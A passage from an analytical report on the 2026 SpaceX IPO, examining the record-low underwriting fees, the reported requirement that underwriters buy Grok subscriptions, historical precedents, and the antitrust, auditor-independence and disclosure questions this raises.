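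Natarajan and colleagues calculated that the waiver cost the banks $75 million. SpaceX announced on June 15 that the banks had used the option in full. This brought the total raised to $86.25 billion and reduced the fee to 0.58% of that amount. A bank that signed up for Grok in early April could not have counted on these terms, because SpaceX was still negotiating the fee two months later.

### How low the fee was

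Banks typically charge 4% to 7% of the money raised in an IPO, but the average IPO raises less than $1 billion. The percentage falls steeply for giant offerings because selling ten times as many shares does not take ten times as much work. It is still usually above 1%, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, raised $25 billion in 2014 and paid its underwriters about $300 million, or 1.2%, including performance fees. Facebook in 2012 and Uber in 2019 paid between 1.1% and 1.3%.

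Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told Tully that the lowest percentage fee for a conventional US offering had been the 0.75% that General Motors paid in 2010. Tully wrote the day before trading began that SpaceX would match that record, but the signed agreement set a lower percentage.

A 1% fee, which is fairly ordinary for a deal of this kind, would have earned the banks $750 million on the main offering, so SpaceX saved $250 million before any income from Grok. Some of the saving may reflect that the banks had less to do. Ramesh (2026) notes in *Smaller lenders sidelined as SpaceX prepares historic IPO* that SpaceX fixed its price at $135 before it had finished meeting investors. It therefore took over a decision on which banks usually give important advice.

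### The subscription as a discount

Suppose a bank earns $100 million from the IPO and pays $20 million a year for Grok. The $20 million is only an illustration, since no bank's price is public. The bank would return a fifth of its fee to SpaceX each year, leaving it with $40 million after three years. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each sold $15 billion of shares in the main offering, so keeping $40 million would give either bank an effective fee of 0.27%, compared with the 0.67% in the prospectus.

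This is the largest possible discount at that price, because it treats Grok as worthless. A bank that gets useful software for its money has given up less. If *F* is the fee, *P* the yearly price of Grok, *V* what a year of Grok is worth to the bank and *n* the number of years, the bank effectively keeps:

*F* − *n* × (*P* − *V*)

If Grok is worth half its price, three years of subscriptions cost the bank a net $30 million, and it keeps $70 million. If the bank would have bought the same contract without the IPO, *V* is at least as high as *P*, and there is no discount. That could easily be true of a small contract, but probably not of one costing tens of millions of dollars.

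The same contract looks much worse for a bank lower down the list. At $20 million a year, it would take 27% of the fee for Bank of America, Citigroup or JPMorgan after one year and 80% after three. One year's payment is twice the fee for Barclays or Wells Fargo, and almost ten times the fee for one of the twelve smallest underwriters. Even 5,000 seats at the list price, or $1.8 million a year, would have used up most of Mizuho's fee. Commitments of tens of millions of dollars therefore make financial sense mainly for the five lead banks. This evidence is circumstantial, since a junior bank might have signed in April hoping for a higher place on the list.

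The cost may also have mattered less inside a bank than these percentages suggest. The investment bankers get credit for the fee, while a subscription can come out of the technology budget. JPMorgan's technology budget is around $18 billion a year, so $20 million is about 0.1% of it. An executive who wanted the mandate could have asked the technology department to pay for the subscription, although no reporting describes how any bank paid.

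### What a bank earns besides the fee

The lead banks could also hope to gain more than the stated fee. A fund that gets IPO shares at the offer price often makes an immediate profit, and it may return part of this to the bank by paying trading commissions that exceed the cost of carrying out its trades. Bankers call the excess "soft dollars". Ritter estimates that funds typically return about 30% of first-day profits this way and says that most of it goes to the lead-left bank, which decides which institutions get the shares.

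SpaceX closed its first day at $161, 19% above the offer price. Tully (2026), in *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX’s blockbuster IPO*, estimates that the company left $17 billion on the table. By Ritter's rule, about $5 billion of that would flow back to the banks, ten times the stated fee.

The true figure is probably lower. Individual investors, who don't pay institutional commissions, usually get 5% or less of an IPO, but they were due to get around 30% of this one. Applying the rule only to the other 70% gives about $3.6 billion, and some of those funds may have paid nothing extra. If Goldman Sachs received even a tenth of that, it would have made $360 million, compared with its $100 million fee. Three years of Grok at $20 million would cost much less than $360 million.

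This affects who had the most reason to please Musk in April. Under the stated fees, each of the top two banks earned only $25 million more than each of the next three. With soft dollars included, the lead-left position could be worth hundreds of millions more than any other, and SpaceX does not seem to have assigned it by April. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the main contenders, therefore had the strongest motive to buy Grok. They would have had the same motive to grant any other favor SpaceX asked.

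Banks with smaller roles stood to gain less. Some had roles that brought no deal credit, according to Bloomberg Law, so the IPO would not improve their standing in the industry rankings. Ramesh suggests that they accepted because a minor role can strengthen ties with a client and lead to later work. *SpaceX IPO a boon for banks, ultrarich* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that banks were also using the offering to build relationships with wealthy customers, who would probably take a large part of the $22.5 billion set aside for individual investors.

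### Why SpaceX might prefer a subscription to a lower fee

SpaceX gets more cash from a fee cut than from a Grok subscription of the same size. It keeps all of a $20 million fee cut, but if the bank buys $20 million of Grok instead, SpaceX has to spend some of that money running the software and supporting the customer. A subscription is more attractive only if SpaceX wants something besides cash.

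SpaceX could well have wanted revenue. A company subtracts underwriting fees from the money it raises in an IPO, so a lower fee does not increase its reported sales or reduce its reported losses. A Grok subscription counts as sales and looks like income that will recur every year, while a saving on the fee happens once. At the offer price, investors were valuing SpaceX at more than 90 times its 2025 revenue. Investors do not value every dollar of sales alike, so a $20 million software contract would add far less than the $1.8 billion which that multiple implies. But with a multiple that high, a company about to list might still prefer a dollar of sales to a dollar off its costs.

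Ahmad Shadid, co-founder of the software company ORGN, made a similar point to Moneywise, asking what could benefit Musk more than "direct revenue into a company that is not profitable". Under accounting rules, SpaceX could not have padded the banks' fees and then booked all of the padding as Grok sales, because a company that pays a customer more than the customer's services are worth must generally subtract the excess from the revenue it gets from that customer. Fees were at a record low, and there is no sign that SpaceX tried to pad them.

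Subscriptions also let SpaceX get a different discount from each bank. The underwriters all earned the same 90 cents a share, but SpaceX could ask a bank that badly wanted the lead role to spend more on Grok than one content with a minor role. Large banks are also valuable customers because their names help sell Grok to other financial firms and their staff can show xAI's engineers where it falls short.

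Banks might prefer buying Grok subscriptions to cutting their underwriting fee, because the fee appears in the prospectus, where the next client can see it and ask for the same terms. Advisor Perspectives raised this concern about the expected OpenAI and Anthropic listings. A software contract does not normally appear in the prospectus, so a bank could give SpaceX a better deal without lowering its disclosed fee.

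That explanation fits the outcome poorly, however. If the banks bought Grok to protect their stated fee, they failed, because SpaceX got a record low percentage and then a waiver worth $75 million. SpaceX may have been strong enough to get both concessions, or the Grok contracts may have been too small to affect the fee talks. Without the contract prices, there is no way to tell which is closer to the truth.

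### Favors in earlier deals

According to Wallstreetcn, large companies often make demands of their bankers and lawyers in big transactions. The best-known precedents involve low fees, loans or favorable research. Public examples of an issuer requiring advisers to buy its own product as a condition of the mandate are much harder to find.

The General Motors offering is the clearest case of banks competing on fees. The US government owned most of the carmaker after bailing it out. According to Ritter, W.R. Hambrecht, a small investment bank, proposed to auction the shares for a 0.75% fee, and Goldman Sachs matched the offer to try to win the business. Advisor Perspectives adds that Wall Street wanted to repair its reputation after its own bailouts and feared a backlash if it made a large profit. Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan led the deal instead of Goldman Sachs. As in SpaceX's case, a powerful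 client could pay little because banks wanted more from the deal than the fee, but the General Motors discount was public and went to the seller as cash.

Toys "R" Us is closer in one respect, because the company made the same request of all the competing banks. Before a planned IPO in 2010, it asked the banks' stock analysts to present their views of the company separately. The analysts knew that their answers would affect who was hired, and their firms offered favorable coverage. The IPO never took place, but the industry's regulator fined ten banks a total of $43.5 million in 2014. Nine of them were later underwriters for SpaceX. Offering favorable coverage is a more serious favor than buying software, because investors were supposed to be able to trust the analysts' opinions.

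Banks have also rewarded the executives who choose them. In the late 1990s, Salomon Smith Barney, then part of Citigroup, gave Bernard Ebbers, chief executive of the telecom company WorldCom, shares in popular IPOs, on which he made about $11 million. WorldCom was paying the bank large fees at the time. Ebbers kept the profit, whereas Grok revenue belongs to SpaceX and benefits Musk only through his shares. To address a related danger, SpaceX promised the banks in their agreement that it had not offered shares reserved for employees and associates in order to "unlawfully influence" how much business a customer or supplier did with it. The promise covers only the offer of those shares, not purchases of Grok.

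Banks most often court founders with loans. Before the office company WeWork tried to go public in 2019, JPMorgan, UBS and Credit Suisse gave its chief executive, Adam Neumann, a credit line of up to $500 million, secured by his shares. JPMorgan had separately lent him $97.5 million, partly in mortgages, and it won the lead-left position. Morgan Stanley, which had also wanted the lead, took no part in the offering, which shows that a large bank could turn down a prominent mandate. WeWork withdrew the IPO that September. A loan is a cheaper favor than a subscription as long as the borrower can repay, because the bank normally gets its money back with interest. The bridge loan to SpaceX from affiliates of ten syndicate banks is in the same category.

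Bankers sometimes become customers to show commitment. Michael Grimes of Morgan Stanley, one of Musk's closest contacts on Wall Street, drove for Uber in his spare time before his bank led the company's 2019 IPO. On the day SpaceX listed, Musk pressed bankers at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to wear green shoes, and he posted a photo of Grimes and other Morgan Stanley executives wearing them. The shoes were a pun on the greenshoe option, for which Musk was paying the bankers nothing. Neither the driving nor the shoes cost a bank much. Grimes seems to have driven for Uber on his own initiative, while the Times described the Grok purchases as a requirement.

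Musk's own earlier deals involved much larger sums. By 2017, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America had lent him more than $600 million, partly against his Tesla shares, while also working on Tesla's share sales. In 2022, seven banks led by Morgan Stanley lent $13 billion for his purchase of Twitter. They had planned to sell the debt to investors quickly, but demand collapsed and they held most of it until early 2025. People involved told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the banks had agreed to lend in large part because of the appeal of working for Musk.

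The banks that financed Musk's purchase of Twitter received very unequal fees from the SpaceX IPO. Morgan Stanley earned $100 million, Bank of America $75 million and Barclays $10 million. Mizuho and Société Générale received $2.1 million each, and the other two lenders, MUFG and BNP Paribas, have no allotment of their own in the agreement. Goldman Sachs, which had advised Twitter rather than Musk on that purchase, got the lead-left position.

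## Whether the law allows such a condition

A company can choose its banks for almost any reason, including that they are good customers, and no US statute specifically forbids it from making its advisers buy its products. The Grok requirement could still have broken more general rules. Antitrust law is the most relevant of these for the banks, though a case based on the reported facts would probably fail. The rules for auditors are much stricter.

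### What antitrust law calls the arrangement

In tying, a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take a second. In reciprocal dealing, a buyer will buy from a supplier only if the supplier buys something in return. SpaceX was buying underwriting, legal and audit services, so the Grok requirement was reciprocal dealing. A lawyer could also call it tying, because underwriters formally buy the new shares from the company before reselling them. The label would make little difference, since appeals courts have mostly judged the two practices by the same tests.

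The earliest cases, which Judge Alarcon (1982) summarizes in *Betaseed v. U & I*, date from the 1930s. Meatpackers that shipped a lot of freight by rail controlled small makers of railroad equipment. They let the railroads know they would ship less unless the railroads bought that equipment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) attacked this as an unfair method of competition. The Grok requirement has the same structure, with underwriting fees in place of freight.

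The Supreme Court considered reciprocity in 1965, in *FTC v. Consolidated Foods*. Consolidated, a food wholesaler and retailer, had bought Gentry, a maker of dehydrated onion and garlic, and then encouraged its suppliers to buy from Gentry. Justice Douglas wrote for the Court that reciprocity brings "an irrelevant and alien factor" into the choice among competing products. Gentry's president admitted that its main rival made a better product, yet Gentry's share of onion sales rose from 28% to 35%. The pressure did not always work, since Gentry's share of garlic sales fell from 51% to 39%.

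*Consolidated Foods* was a merger case, in which the government had to show only that the purchase of Gentry would probably reduce competition. A challenge to the Grok requirement itself would more likely rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans contracts that restrain trade. Alarcon's opinion lists what a plaintiff must prove:

1. The arrangement links two separate products or services.
2. The company coerced its trading partners into accepting the link.
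3. The company has enough economic power in the first market to restrict competition in the second.
4. The link affects more than a trivial amount of business in the second market.

A plaintiff who proves all four doesn't have to show separately that competition suffered. The company can still defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate purpose and no less restrictive way of achieving it. A plaintiff who cannot prove the company's power has to show actual harm to competition in the second market, under a harder test called the rule of reason.

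Two of the four elements of a tying claim are easy to meet here. Underwriting and chatbots are plainly separate, and tens of millions of dollars is a large enough sum, since the Supreme Court accepted about $500,000 of yearly salt sales in a 1947 tying case. The outcome of a lawsuit would depend on the other two elements, coercion and market power.

### Whether SpaceX coerced the banks

Courts distinguish coercive reciprocity, in which one side uses its leverage, from mutual reciprocity, in which firms of similar buying power agree to trade with each other. A federal court in New York said in 1966 that both could violate the Sherman Act, but the later appeals cases concern the coercive kind.

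The Times reported that Musk was "requiring" the purchases and had "insisted" on them, which supports a claim of coercion. But Bloomberg's *Goldman CEO Slides Into Musk's DMs During Bid to Lead SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs's chief executive, David Solomon, sent Musk direct messages on X while the bank was campaigning to lead the IPO. The messages helped draw attention to the bank's commitments to Musk and his businesses, which include xAI. This does not establish that Goldman Sachs bought Grok, but SpaceX's lawyers could cite it as evidence that banks offered favors voluntarily. A plaintiff could answer that a bank offers what it knows the client wants.

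A plaintiff might not need direct proof of a threat. Alarcon held that a court can infer coercion if an appreciable number of buyers accepted burdensome terms from a company with enough market power. The Times reported that "some" banks had agreed, and the syndicate already had at least 21. If only two or three agreed, that might not be enough to infer coercion. The contract terms, which would show how burdensome the purchases were, are not public.

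### Whether SpaceX had market power

In the *Betaseed* case, Washington's sugar beet growers could sell only to U & I, the only processor within practical shipping distance. U & I agreed to buy only beets grown from its own seed or from seed it had approved, and it never approved a competitor's seed under its regular contract. Growers who had ordered all their seed from Betaseed, a rival, canceled orders worth $287,675. The appeals court sent the case back for trial.

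A bank that lost SpaceX's business could still sell its services to every other company raising money. The total underwriting fee of $500 million is about a quarter of what Morgan Stanley alone earned from share sales in 2025. SpaceX's share of all underwriting spending was therefore far below the level at which courts presume market power. Judge Becker of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found a 25% share too low in *Brokerage Concepts v. US Healthcare Inc* (1998), and noted that no court since 1984 had inferred substantial power from a share under 30%.

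That case is the closest modern parallel to the Grok requirement. U.S. Healthcare, a large health insurer, would not let a small pharmacy chain, Gary's, add a new store to its network unless Gary's hired one of the insurer's subsidiaries to manage the chain's employee health benefits. Gary's gave in and dropped its existing benefits manager, Brokerage Concepts, which sued. A jury awarded Brokerage Concepts $200,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, but the appeals court threw out the antitrust verdict.

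Brokerage Concepts tried to define the market as U.S. Healthcare's own members, which would have given the insurer a 100% share. Becker rejected this because a pharmacy can replace those customers with others. A court would probably reject a market limited to the SpaceX IPO for the same reason. A plaintiff might do better with a market for giant technology listings, in which the only expected clients were SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX's share of that market would be large, but the plaintiff would have to explain why a bank could not make up the lost fees on smaller deals.

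Banks could also argue that they were locked in, because a condition that came after months of unpaid work would be harder to refuse than one announced at the start. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 1992 about owners of Kodak copiers, who could not avoid Kodak's terms for spare parts without buying a new machine. But wasted preparation for one deal is a smaller and more ordinary business loss, since banks routinely pitch for work they don't win.

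In his *Consolidated Foods* concurrence, Justice Stewart pointed out that the same buyer can have power over some suppliers and very little over others. Consolidated could not coerce Armour or Swift, whose brands its stores needed, but small food processors depended on it. SpaceX's banks are harder to divide this way, because the junior banks were easier to replace but the lead banks had more to lose, and all of them had other clients.

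### Whether rival chatbot makers lost sales

Without proof of market power, a plaintiff would have to show that the Grok requirement harmed competition among chatbot makers. Becker held that one lost contract was not enough, because antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. The judge also noted that large pharmacy chains that accepted U.S. Healthcare's terms had offered its insurance to their employees alongside other plans, so the insurer's rivals had not necessarily lost anything.

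The banks were in much the same position as those chains, since large banks already used several AI models at once. If a bank paid for Grok and kept its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, those companies might have lost some future growth but no existing business. No reporting identifies a bank that canceled a rival's contract because of the IPO.

Grok's small market share also weakens the case. Gentry and its main rival together had about 90% of their market, so there were few alternatives if reciprocity shut one of them out. SpaceX could argue that a few large customers would help Grok, a newcomer, compete with stronger suppliers. Alarcon objects to reciprocity in general because customers stop choosing on price and quality, and a rival without similar leverage cannot respond by improving its product. That is a good reason to dislike the practice, but it does not show that a few banks'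 subscriptions changed the market.

The FTC could also act under the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and does not require a full Sherman Act case. The agency actively pursued reciprocity in the late 1960s and early 1970s but has shown little interest in it for decades. Even in *Consolidated Foods*, Justice Harlan thought the evidence would have been too weak under the FTC Act.

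### Extortion and interference with contracts

Brokerage Concepts had also accused U.S. Healthcare of extortion, which under federal law can include the wrongful use of economic fear. The appeals court rejected that claim because the two companies had exchanged things of value and Gary's had no right to be free of the fear of exclusion, since no Pennsylvania law entitled a pharmacy to join an insurer's network. A bank has no legal right to SpaceX's business either, so by the same reasoning, making it buy Grok to keep the mandate is hard bargaining rather than extortion.

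The court sent the remaining claim, interference with a contract, back for a new trial. Becker concluded that under Pennsylvania law a company can act wrongfully when it uses economic pressure in one market to take a rival's customer in an unrelated one. This theory would suit OpenAI or Anthropic better than an antitrust claim, because one lost contract could be enough, without proof about the whole market.

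A rival would still need to find that contract and show that pressure from SpaceX caused the loss. Shift4's switch from ChatGPT to Grok would not qualify, because the company had no reported role in the IPO. State law varies. In New York, where four of the five lead banks have their headquarters, a rival that has lost only a prospective deal must generally show that SpaceX's conduct was itself a crime or another civil wrong.

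### How the February merger changed the analysis

While xAI was still a separate company, the same condition would have raised a question of self-dealing, because Musk would have been using SpaceX's bargaining power to enrich another company he controlled. A bank willing to give up $20 million for the mandate could have given it to SpaceX instead, through a lower fee.

Directors and officers owe their company a duty of loyalty, so a court could have asked whether the arrangement was fair to SpaceX or whether people without a stake in xAI had approved it. Commercial bribery laws might also have been relevant. New York's covers giving an agent a benefit, without the employer's consent, to influence how the agent handles the employer's business. A prosecution would have been difficult because a payment to xAI would have benefited Musk only through his shares, and SpaceX's board might have consented.

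The merger removed most of this problem because the money now goes to SpaceX and benefits all its shareholders. The remaining question is whether Musk asked for the subscriptions before the merger. SpaceX was already choosing its senior banks by then, and no published account gives the date of his first request. Any large commitment made before the merger would also have supported the value placed on xAI. Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objects in her letter to the SEC that Musk was on both sides of the merger and could have inflated the price.

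The merger also resembles the purchase of Gentry, since it gave SpaceX a product that it could pressure its suppliers to buy. This resemblance would not be enough to challenge the merger. Stewart warned in *Consolidated Foods* that the mere opportunity for reciprocity does not make an acquisition illegal. Musk also controlled both companies before the merger, so he could have made the same demand without it.

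Few shareholders could bring a self-dealing claim, because SpaceX allows only holders of at least 3% of its shares to sue its directors or executives on the company's behalf. Warren cites a Financial Times calculation that such a stake would be worth $52.5 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. SpaceX's terms also direct shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and arbitration, and prohibit class actions. Lawyers expect challenges to this untested system, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*.

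### Banking law and the underwriting rules

Section 106 of the Bank Holding Company Act Amendments of 1970 is an anti-tying law specifically for banks. A bank may not lend money or provide a service on condition that the customer buys certain other services from it or its affiliates. The section also bans some reciprocal dealing, such as a loan granted only if the borrower supplies the bank with something unrelated. Congress was worried about banks' power over companies that need credit.

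Each of these prohibitions restricts what "a bank" may do. SpaceX is the customer, and section 106 does not restrict the conditions that a customer sets for its bank. A bank could have broken the law if it had refused to join SpaceX's bridge loan unless SpaceX hired its securities arm for the IPO, but there is no report that any bank did so.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, also has underwriting rules, which bind its members, including the underwriters, but not the company selling the shares. Rule 5110 bars members from taking part in a public offering on unfair or unreasonable terms. It mainly protects companies and investors from excessive underwriting compensation, so FINRA looks at everything of value underwriters receive for their work, including shares, expenses and rights to future business.

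The underwriters paid SpaceX for Grok, which reduced what they earned, and FINRA's Rule 5110 sets no minimum for underwriters' compensation. The rule could become relevant if SpaceX had sold them Grok at an unusually low price, because FINRA might count the discount as part of their compensation.

Other FINRA rules cover related favors but do not fit this one:

- Rule 3220 limits gifts to a client's employees. A software contract pays the client itself.
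- Rule 5131 bans "spinning", the allocation of IPO shares to executives in return for their company's banking business, as Salomon Smith Barney did with WorldCom's chief executive.
- Rule 5121 deals with conflicts of interest, such as an underwriter that owns a large part of the company or will receive at least 5% of the money raised as repayment of a loan. Being the company's customer is not on its list.

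FINRA also has a general rule, Rule 2010, that requires "high standards of commercial honor". FINRA could in theory use this rule against a bank that paid far more than Grok was worth to win the mandate. But banks openly compete for mandates by cutting their fees, and FINRA would have to explain why a hidden discount is dishonorable when an open one is not. Its best argument would be about disclosure to investors, which is a separate legal question.

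### The auditor

Because investors rely on an auditor's impartial judgment, the SEC restricts even dealings that would be harmless between a company and its bank.

Under SEC Rule 2-01, an accountant is not independent if it has "any direct or material indirect business relationship" with an audit client. The word "material" limits only indirect relationships, so a direct one can be a violation however small. The rule makes an exception when the auditor is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business", so Deloitte, which audits Microsoft, can still use Microsoft's software.

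It is unsettled whether PwC could rely on that exception for a purchase that Musk demanded, and the SEC has not publicly ruled on a similar case. In PwC's favor, the exception describes the auditor's role and does not mention its motive, so a firm that pays the normal price for software its staff will use is a consumer even if it also wants to please the client. But "ordinary course" suggests that the firm bought the product the way it buys other software. That would be hard to argue if the firm skipped its usual tests, bought far more seats than its staff needed or signed the contract to keep the audit.

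PwC would also have to pass the same rule's general test, under which a reasonable investor who knew all the facts must think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. An investor might well doubt the impartiality of an auditor that had just given in to an improper demand from the chief executive. But every auditor already depends on its client for fees, and a modest software bill adds little to that pressure.

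The safest purchase would therefore be a small one at list price, made after a normal review and for internal use. Reselling Grok would be riskier. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, but a similar deal with SpaceX would make PwC the business partner of a company it audits. In 2004, an SEC administrative judge barred Ernst & Young from taking new public-company audit clients for six months because of its joint business with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited.

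Another rule, on improper influence on audits, forbids officers and directors from coercing or manipulating an auditor when they know or should know that doing so could make the accounts materially misleading. A demand to buy chatbot subscriptions would not meet that test by itself. It might if Musk had linked the purchase to how PwC treated a particular item, but nobody has reported that.

PwC had not finished its audit report in early April, so it still had to be independent of SpaceX at the time of any purchase then. Losing that independence could have forced SpaceX to have its accounts audited again and delayed the listing. SpaceX therefore had at least as much reason as PwC to want the auditor exempted or its purchase kept small. The lack of any report that PwC subscribed is consistent with an exemption or a small purchase but doesn't prove either.

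### The law firms

State bar rules restrict what lawyers may give in return for work. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 7.2, on which most states base their own, forbids a lawyer to give anything of value "for recommending the lawyer's services". The rule is mainly aimed at paid referrals, and SpaceX hired Gibson Dunn rather than recommending it to anyone. California, where Gibson Dunn has its headquarters, has a broader rule that also covers value given for "securing" a lawyer's services. A regulator could try to apply that rule to a client's demand, but if the software was worth the price, the firm would not obviously have given anything away.

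Another rule, Model Rule 1.8, covers business deals between lawyers and their clients. It requires fair terms, written disclosure and the client's informed consent, because lawyers can take advantage of clients who trust them. The official commentary exempts standard purchases of products that the client sells to the public, which would include an ordinary Grok subscription. The danger of a lawyer exploiting a client is also missing here, since the client was pressing the lawyer.

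Davis Polk was in a more awkward position because it represented the underwriters. Companies going public sometimes suggest which law firm their banks should hire. If SpaceX had recommended Davis Polk to the banks on condition that the firm buy Grok subscriptions, the arrangement would have been much closer to a paid referral. No source reports that SpaceX chose or recommended the firm.

Davis Polk also had to keep its clients' information confidential and avoid business interests that could weaken its work for them. A large Grok contract would have given it a commercial tie to SpaceX, which was on the other side of the underwriting agreement. Using Grok on the deal would have been worse, because the banks' legal advice could have ended up on SpaceX's servers. The firm could have avoided that by keeping the IPO files out of Grok.

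### Complaints to regulators

As of early December 2026, no regulator, court or rival is publicly known to have acted over the Grok requirement, and no detailed legal analysis of it by a named lawyer or scholar has surfaced. The SEC and the FTC usually keep early inquiries confidential, so there could be an inquiry that has not been announced.

People who asked the SEC to examine the IPO focused on other matters. On May 6, a month after the Times report, the president of the teachers' union AFT (2026) wrote to the SEC's chairman on behalf of 1.8 million members. She asked for a rigorous review of how SpaceX recognized revenue, dealt with related parties and had its accounts audited. She also warned that conflicts of interest among the 21 banks might leave investors without independent research. The letter does not mention the Grok requirement, which would have been relevant to several of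 these points.

Senator Warren then asked the SEC, in a letter dated June 9, to delay the IPO, mainly because of SpaceX's valuation, Musk's control and changes to stock index rules that would make index funds buy the shares. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026) presents the same concerns. SpaceX began trading on June 12.

On June 16, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC that SpaceX had left out important details about its purchase of xAI. One was the departure of xAI co-founders after the deal, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

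The firms best placed to bring a case had reasons not to. A bank that complained would have had to accuse a client it wanted to keep and explain its own purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed evidence from banks that were already their customers and might soon be needed as their underwriters. In the *Brokerage Concepts* case, two grocery chains with pharmacies did complain about U.S. Healthcare's terms. After New Jersey's insurance department intervened, the insurer admitted their stores without making them offer its coverage. The banks had no comparable regulator to turn to, because none of the agencies that oversee them has a rule about what a client may ask them to buy.

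## What the prospectus told investors in May and June 2026

US securities law does not stop a company from making unusual demands of its banks, but the company must tell investors about any sufficiently important dealings with them. SpaceX published its registration statement on May 20, almost seven weeks after the Times report, amended it on June 1 and June 3, and filed the final prospectus on June 12. The underwriting section has one sentence about the banks as customers, which does not mention Grok or any amount of money.

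### The sentence about customers

SpaceX's March draft described some of the banks as customers "in arm's length transactions". SpaceX repeated the sentence word for word in its second confidential draft, of May 7, and kept it in the amendments of June 1 and June 3 (*S-1/A#2*). The public filing of May 20 almost certainly had the sentence too, since it came between the second draft and the first amendment. The final prospectus probably did as well, because SpaceX had only nine days left to change the wording and no obvious reason to do so.

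SpaceX wrote the sentence before the Times article appeared, so it was not a response to the article. The company left the sentence unchanged afterwards while revising the text around it. Between March and May, it added that the banks might provide loans secured by SpaceX's securities. By June, it had added the names of its lenders and of Morgan Stanley, its adviser on the purchase of xAI, but not the names of the customers.

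Technology companies often put a sentence like this in a prospectus because large banks buy from many suppliers. It would be true whether a bank had a few Starlink dishes or a $50 million Grok contract. Investors could not learn from it how many banks were customers, what they had bought, or whether buying was a condition of working on the IPO.

If the Times report is right, "arm's length" is the hardest part of the sentence to defend. Accountants mostly use the phrase to separate ordinary business from dealings between related parties, such as two companies with the same owner. According to the May draft, PwC's audit report has a special paragraph on SpaceX's "significant transactions with related parties", a category that covers Musk's other companies but not the banks. The sentence is accurate in this narrow sense, because the banks are independent of SpaceX and a bank that buys software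 to win a large fee is acting in its own interest.

But many readers would take the phrase to mean that the banks paid what Grok was worth to them. A bank that bought Grok only to keep its place on the IPO did not do that, or at least was bargaining over more than Grok's price. A court would have to decide how a reasonable investor would have understood the phrase.

One other passage on the offering mentions SpaceX's business partners. SpaceX reserved up to 5% of the shares, worth $3.75 billion at the offer price, for employees and people its executives selected. According to the June amendments, these could include "parties with whom we have a business relationship". The buyers could sell immediately, although the March draft would have made them wait. The filings do not connect these shares to Grok customers.

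### The loans

SpaceX was much more specific about the banks' lending. Affiliates of the five lead banks were lenders or agents on its bridge loan, and affiliates of Barclays, Deutsche Bank, RBC, UBS and Wells Fargo were lenders. All of these banks except JPMorgan were also lenders under a separate credit facility. SpaceX named the banks that had arranged that facility and disclosed that a Bank of America affiliate administered it.

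The bridge loan was for $20 billion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. It replaced expensive debt that SpaceX had taken on with xAI, including notes that yielded roughly 12%. The Next Web estimates that the new loan halved the cost of this debt.

The ten lenders were also the ten largest underwriters, and none of the twelve small underwriters was a lender. This does not prove that SpaceX gave out underwriting roles in return for loans, because only a large bank can easily do either job. Investors could see the overlap in the prospectus and judge it for themselves, but they could not do the same for Grok because SpaceX did not say which banks were customers.

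The loans also gave the banks an interest in the IPO beyond their fees, because a company with fresh capital is more likely to repay. Ten days after the listing, SpaceX announced in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026) that it would sell bonds and repay the bridge loan in full, so it did not need to use the IPO money for the repayment.

### What SpaceX had to disclose about its underwriters

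Item 508 of the SEC's Regulation S-K covers what a prospectus must say about the plan for selling the shares. Paragraph (a) requires the company to name the principal underwriters and the amount each will take, and to "identify each such underwriter having a material relationship" with it and state what the relationship is. Paragraph (e) requires a full account of what the underwriters earn. Under a Grok contract, the underwriter pays the company, so only the rule on material relationships clearly applies.

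SpaceX named each lender and described its role, as Item 508 requires for a material relationship. It did not do the same for the banks that were its customers. The prospectus therefore complies with Item 508 only if none of those customer relationships, including any Grok contracts, was material.

The Supreme Court set the usual test of materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, meaning that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The test has no fixed dollar threshold.

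Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error below 5% is immaterial. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued in 1999, the SEC's staff accepted this as a first step but warned companies against relying on it alone. A smaller error can be material if, for example, it hides a change in a trend, makes a loss look like a profit or affects a part of the business that the company has presented as important. The bulletin covers errors in accounts, but lawyers apply similar reasoning to other disclosures.

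SpaceX also had to avoid half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. If Musk did make the purchases a condition, an investor could argue that SpaceX should not have described the banks as arm's-length customers without mentioning the condition. SpaceX wrote that the banks "are currently" customers, as well as that they might become customers, so an investor could not successfully make the common complaint that a prospectus presented something as a mere possibility after it had already happened.

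Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of newly registered shares sue over a material misstatement or omission, generally without proving intent to deceive. Underwriters can also be liable unless they show that they made a reasonable investigation. For most of a prospectus, this means checking what the company has told them, but each bank already knew what it had bought from SpaceX and why. A bank that bought Grok because Musk required it would have struggled to argue that it could not have known what the sentence left out.

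### How large the purchases were beside SpaceX's accounts

AI was the smallest of SpaceX's three segments by revenue in 2025. It brought in $3.20 billion, compared with $11.39 billion for Connectivity and $4.09 billion for Space, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a summary of the May 20 filing. The AI segment made an adjusted loss of $1.2 billion that year, while Starlink made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Space and AI both lost money again in the first quarter of 2026.

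The size of the Grok contracts is unknown, so any test of materiality has to assume a figure. The table compares three possible totals with SpaceX's revenue, the AI segment's revenue and TechSpot's estimate of about $1 billion a year for xAI's AI sales.

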